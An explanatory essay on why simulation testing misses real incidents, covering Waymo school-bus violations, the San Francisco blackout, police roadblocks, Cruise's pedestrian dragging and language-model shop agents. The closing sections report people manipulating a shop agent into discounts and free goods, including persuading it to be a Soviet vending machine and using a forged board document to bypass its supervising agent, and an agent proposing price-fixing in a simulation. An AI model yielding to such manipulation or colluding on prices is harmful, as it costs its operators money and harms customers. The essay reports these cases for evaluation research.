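Waymo explained the cause in a December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do in a software release dated 20 August 2025. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

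Waymo's cars had tried not to block buses before August, and the buses had not changed. The episode became common enough to notice only because of the new version of the agent. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and police or school authorities issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November.

Exposing this fault may not have required reactive simulation, even though it involved two parties. The bus stood still with its lights flashing, and the car wrongly predicted a conflict. Replaying a log of an older encounter would have shown the new software the same kind of stationary bus, and the car might have driven past it in the replay. The log would have needed to include whatever details triggered the wrong prediction, which the recall report does not specify. Waymo says it validated the correction before installing it, but the report does not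 describe the tests.

### Violations after the correction

Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November 2025. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* that Austin's school district had recorded 19 school bus violations by early December. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations occurred after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The count reached 23 by late January, and according to Education Week (2026), the district said the violations had continued after the recall.

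The incident on 12 January suggests how that could happen. The correction stopped a car from giving more weight to clearing the bus's path than to staying put, but it could not prevent an assistant from telling the car that the bus's signals were off. As with the flooded streets, developers measuring recall on field incidents would miss the difference if their scenario list put both causes in one class.

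NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction. The inquiry, which is not a finding that Waymo was at fault, will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB was still working on the probable cause of the Austin incidents when it published its preliminary report in March.

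Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The strength of that evidence depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 100, with 95% confidence. An illegal pass may also go uncited if no camera or police officer records it.

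### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which looks like a success if each crossing is judged separately.

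Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, which slowed the answers and left some cars waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m.

The mechanism is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the staff can answer 80 requests a minute and the cars send 120. The number of unanswered requests then grows by 40 a minute, and the delay for a new request is

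delay = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes elapsed / answers per minute

After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. If demand then drops to 60 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests per minute | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 400 | 5 minutes |
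| 30 | 120 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 60 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90 | 60 | 0 | None |

A half-hour surge therefore causes an hour and a half of delays. A trial at half the load, 60 requests a minute, would not have revealed the problem, because the staff could have kept up indefinitely.

Testing one car at a time cannot reveal this problem, because a car tested alone gets an answer to its request within seconds and crosses safely. In the fleet, each request lengthens the wait for all the others, even though the cars never communicate. In this rare interaction, most of the other parties are copies of the agent under test.

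Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require answering the request from the car at the front first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suggests that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

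To reproduce the jam, a simulator would need hundreds of cars, a blackout that affects them all at once, and a limited number of remote assistants. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That can be plenty when cars need help at unrelated times, but far too few when they all need it for the same reason. A developer could model the queue for help without simulating realistic human drivers.

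### The second queue

To simulate the consequences for the city, a model would need to include emergency response and Waymo's hotline as well as a queue of cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers who needed cars moved had to call Waymo's hotline, which was also overloaded. They made 31 calls in about five hours, and one person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports of blocked roads peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

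A smaller version of this had already happened in the city on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, disputed that the blackout itself was an unusual test, saying in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* that "California loses power all the time."

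Some experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo later blamed the volume of requests. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be how the company managed its operations, not the software in the cars. If so, even a perfect evaluation of the driving software would have missed the problem, because it would not have covered the staff or the hotline.

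Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. San Francisco wants regulators to require joint exercises with the city's emergency services. These would also be simulations, but with real dispatchers and Waymo staff.

### When police replace the usual rules

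In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision, but California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It is still working on a correction.

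The ban also followed an encounter with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past one and went onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

A simulator could easily make a patrol car weave along a fixed path, which would be enough to test whether the agent stays behind it. But if the agent tries to pass, the simulated officer must notice and move to block it. Ordinary traffic recordings contain few such moments for a driver model to learn from.

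The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. To reproduce this, a simulator would need an officer whose instructions can change while the car cannot see them, and a vehicle or person that blocks the car's view at the wrong moment. The agent has to remember the last instruction and decide how long to trust it.

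Before it began carrying passengers on freeways, Waymo tested its cars in simulation with varied behaviour by other road users, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo also worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures for freeway driving. Waymo may never have simulated a rolling roadblock, or its car may have passed a test with a simulated one that differed from the real one in an important detail.

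### Cruise and the second mistake

An older case shows why a simulation should not always end at the first collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise explained in a recall report the following month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a side impact, it was designed to move the car out of traffic instead of leaving it where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour, but California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

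To reproduce this incident, a simulator would have needed a human driver who hits a pedestrian, a pedestrian whose body moves realistically after the impact, and a robotaxi close enough to hit her. It would also have had to keep running after the collision. The crash-rate calculations described earlier end an episode at a collision, so this episode would have ended with one that another driver had started, before the robotaxi made the mistake of moving again.

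The decision to pull over is much easier to test separately. A developer could start a simulation just after the impact, with a person under the car, and check whether the car stays still, but somebody would first have to think of that starting position.

### A shopkeeper with real customers

Mistakes by language-model agents rarely lead to an official investigation, so public accounts of them are less detailed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a useful exception because a simulation of the same job already existed.

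In that simulation, *Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, but the customers are an equation:

units sold ≈ usual sales × price effect × day × season × weather × variety of products

The simulated customers in the original test buy less when a price goes up, but they never ask for a discount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that test, turned its initial $500 into an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

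For Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Employees messaged the agent and talked it into giving them discount codes and some free products. Other customers then cited those discounts to argue for lower prices. One employee questioned the staff discount, since nearly all the shop's customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

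A later trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom had similar results. Joanna Stern reported in December 2025 that one journalist took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then temporarily made everything free. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first, but the journalist got around it with a forged document from the company's board. The trial lost hundreds of dollars.

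The original *Vending-Bench* cannot produce these losses, no matter how many times it is run, because its customers cannot speak. A language model playing the customer could at least ask for a discount, but the simulated users in customer-service tests are usually more cooperative than people, and few tests last 140 messages. To reproduce what happened in the office, the simulator would also need customers who hear about each other's discounts and come back the next day with a new argument.

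Andon Labs released a second version in November 2025, with suppliers who try to overcharge and customers who demand refunds. This version covers more of the job, but a forged board document would still appear only if someone thought to include one or a simulated customer was inventive enough to produce one.

Neither trial shows how often such losses would occur in an ordinary shop, because many of the employees and journalists were trying to outwit the agent for fun. Most people buying a snack would not spend hours doing that.

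### What reconstruction can add

After an incident, developers can rebuild it in simulation and change one thing at a time to see what would have prevented it. Waymo did this with crashes between human drivers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon et al., 2021) reconstructs 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, then replaces one of the drivers with Waymo's driving software and reruns the scene.

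In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made four less severe and left three unchanged.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that stops at red lights automatically avoids crashes caused by running them. The second is a better test of how the software handles other people's mistakes. But in both cases the other party kept to its reconstructed path, as in log replay, so the study could not show how that person would have reacted to a different driver. Human drivers had also caused all of the crashes, so the study could not reveal new kinds of crash that a robotaxi might cause.

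On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

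That comparison starts when the child appears and takes the car's speed as given. For a car braking at a constant rate, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled. If the car had begun braking equally hard at the same spot, the highest speed from which it could have stopped in time is

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

So approaching about 1 mph slower might have prevented the collision. The calculation assumes that the child would have run out at the same moment relative to the car. A human driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down more than that, or might have been going faster than the Waymo car. A reconstruction that began ten seconds earlier could have included the driver's choice of speed, but it would have needed a model of how people drive past schools as well as how quickly they brake.

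Reconstruction could also help with the other incidents. For the Austin bus, investigators could show many remote assistants the same scene with and without passing traffic, and compare how often they answer wrongly. For the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could replay the actual requests with different numbers of staff, or with its new blackout alert turned on. It would know most of the inputs to that replay, because its computers recorded when each car asked and when it got an answer.

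### What companies do not publish

An incident does not prove that simulation missed the situation that led to it. The developer may never have simulated that situation, or the agent may have passed a simulated version that differed in some details. The agent may also have failed in simulation, and the developer may have considered the risk acceptable or believed a later change had fixed the problem. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without records of what the developer ran before the incident.

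Companies have little reason to publish such records, and even basic facts about incidents can take weeks to come out. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled in San Francisco, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself, and some stops had causes unrelated to dark traffic signals. At another hearing in March, the company would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing on the school buses does not show the total number of incidents either.

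Public incidents are a biased sample. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes illegally, while a car that cuts off a cyclist on an empty street may leave no record outside the company that operates it. San Francisco's transport agency says its count of blocked buses and trams is much too low because staff were busy keeping services running. Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it operates far more driverless cars in the United States than anyone else.

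Successes are even harder to see, because outsiders seldom hear about a fault that engineers found in simulation and corrected before release.

### Interactions that simulation found first

A few published cases come close to showing simulation finding an interaction before it happened. In 2020, Waymo published data from 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona with safety drivers. Whenever a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. It reported 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which occurred only in simulation. Those 29 let engineers study collisions that people had prevented. But the encounters had begun on real roads, so the simulator generated only their outcomes, which depended on its model of how other road users would react.

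In February 2026, Andon Labs reported price-fixing among language-model agents in a simulation, a version of *Vending-Bench* where several agents run competing machines. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixing prices and its competitors went along with it, though nobody had told it to form a cartel. Developers therefore had a specific behaviour to look for before giving competing agents control of real prices. The strongest evidence would come from a developer who records an interaction in simulation, leaves the agent unchanged, and later sees the same interaction in real use. Neither case provides this. No responsible developer would leave an agent unchanged after seeing a dangerous interaction, so the best available substitute is to show that an older version, already in use elsewhere, later failed as the simulation had predicted.
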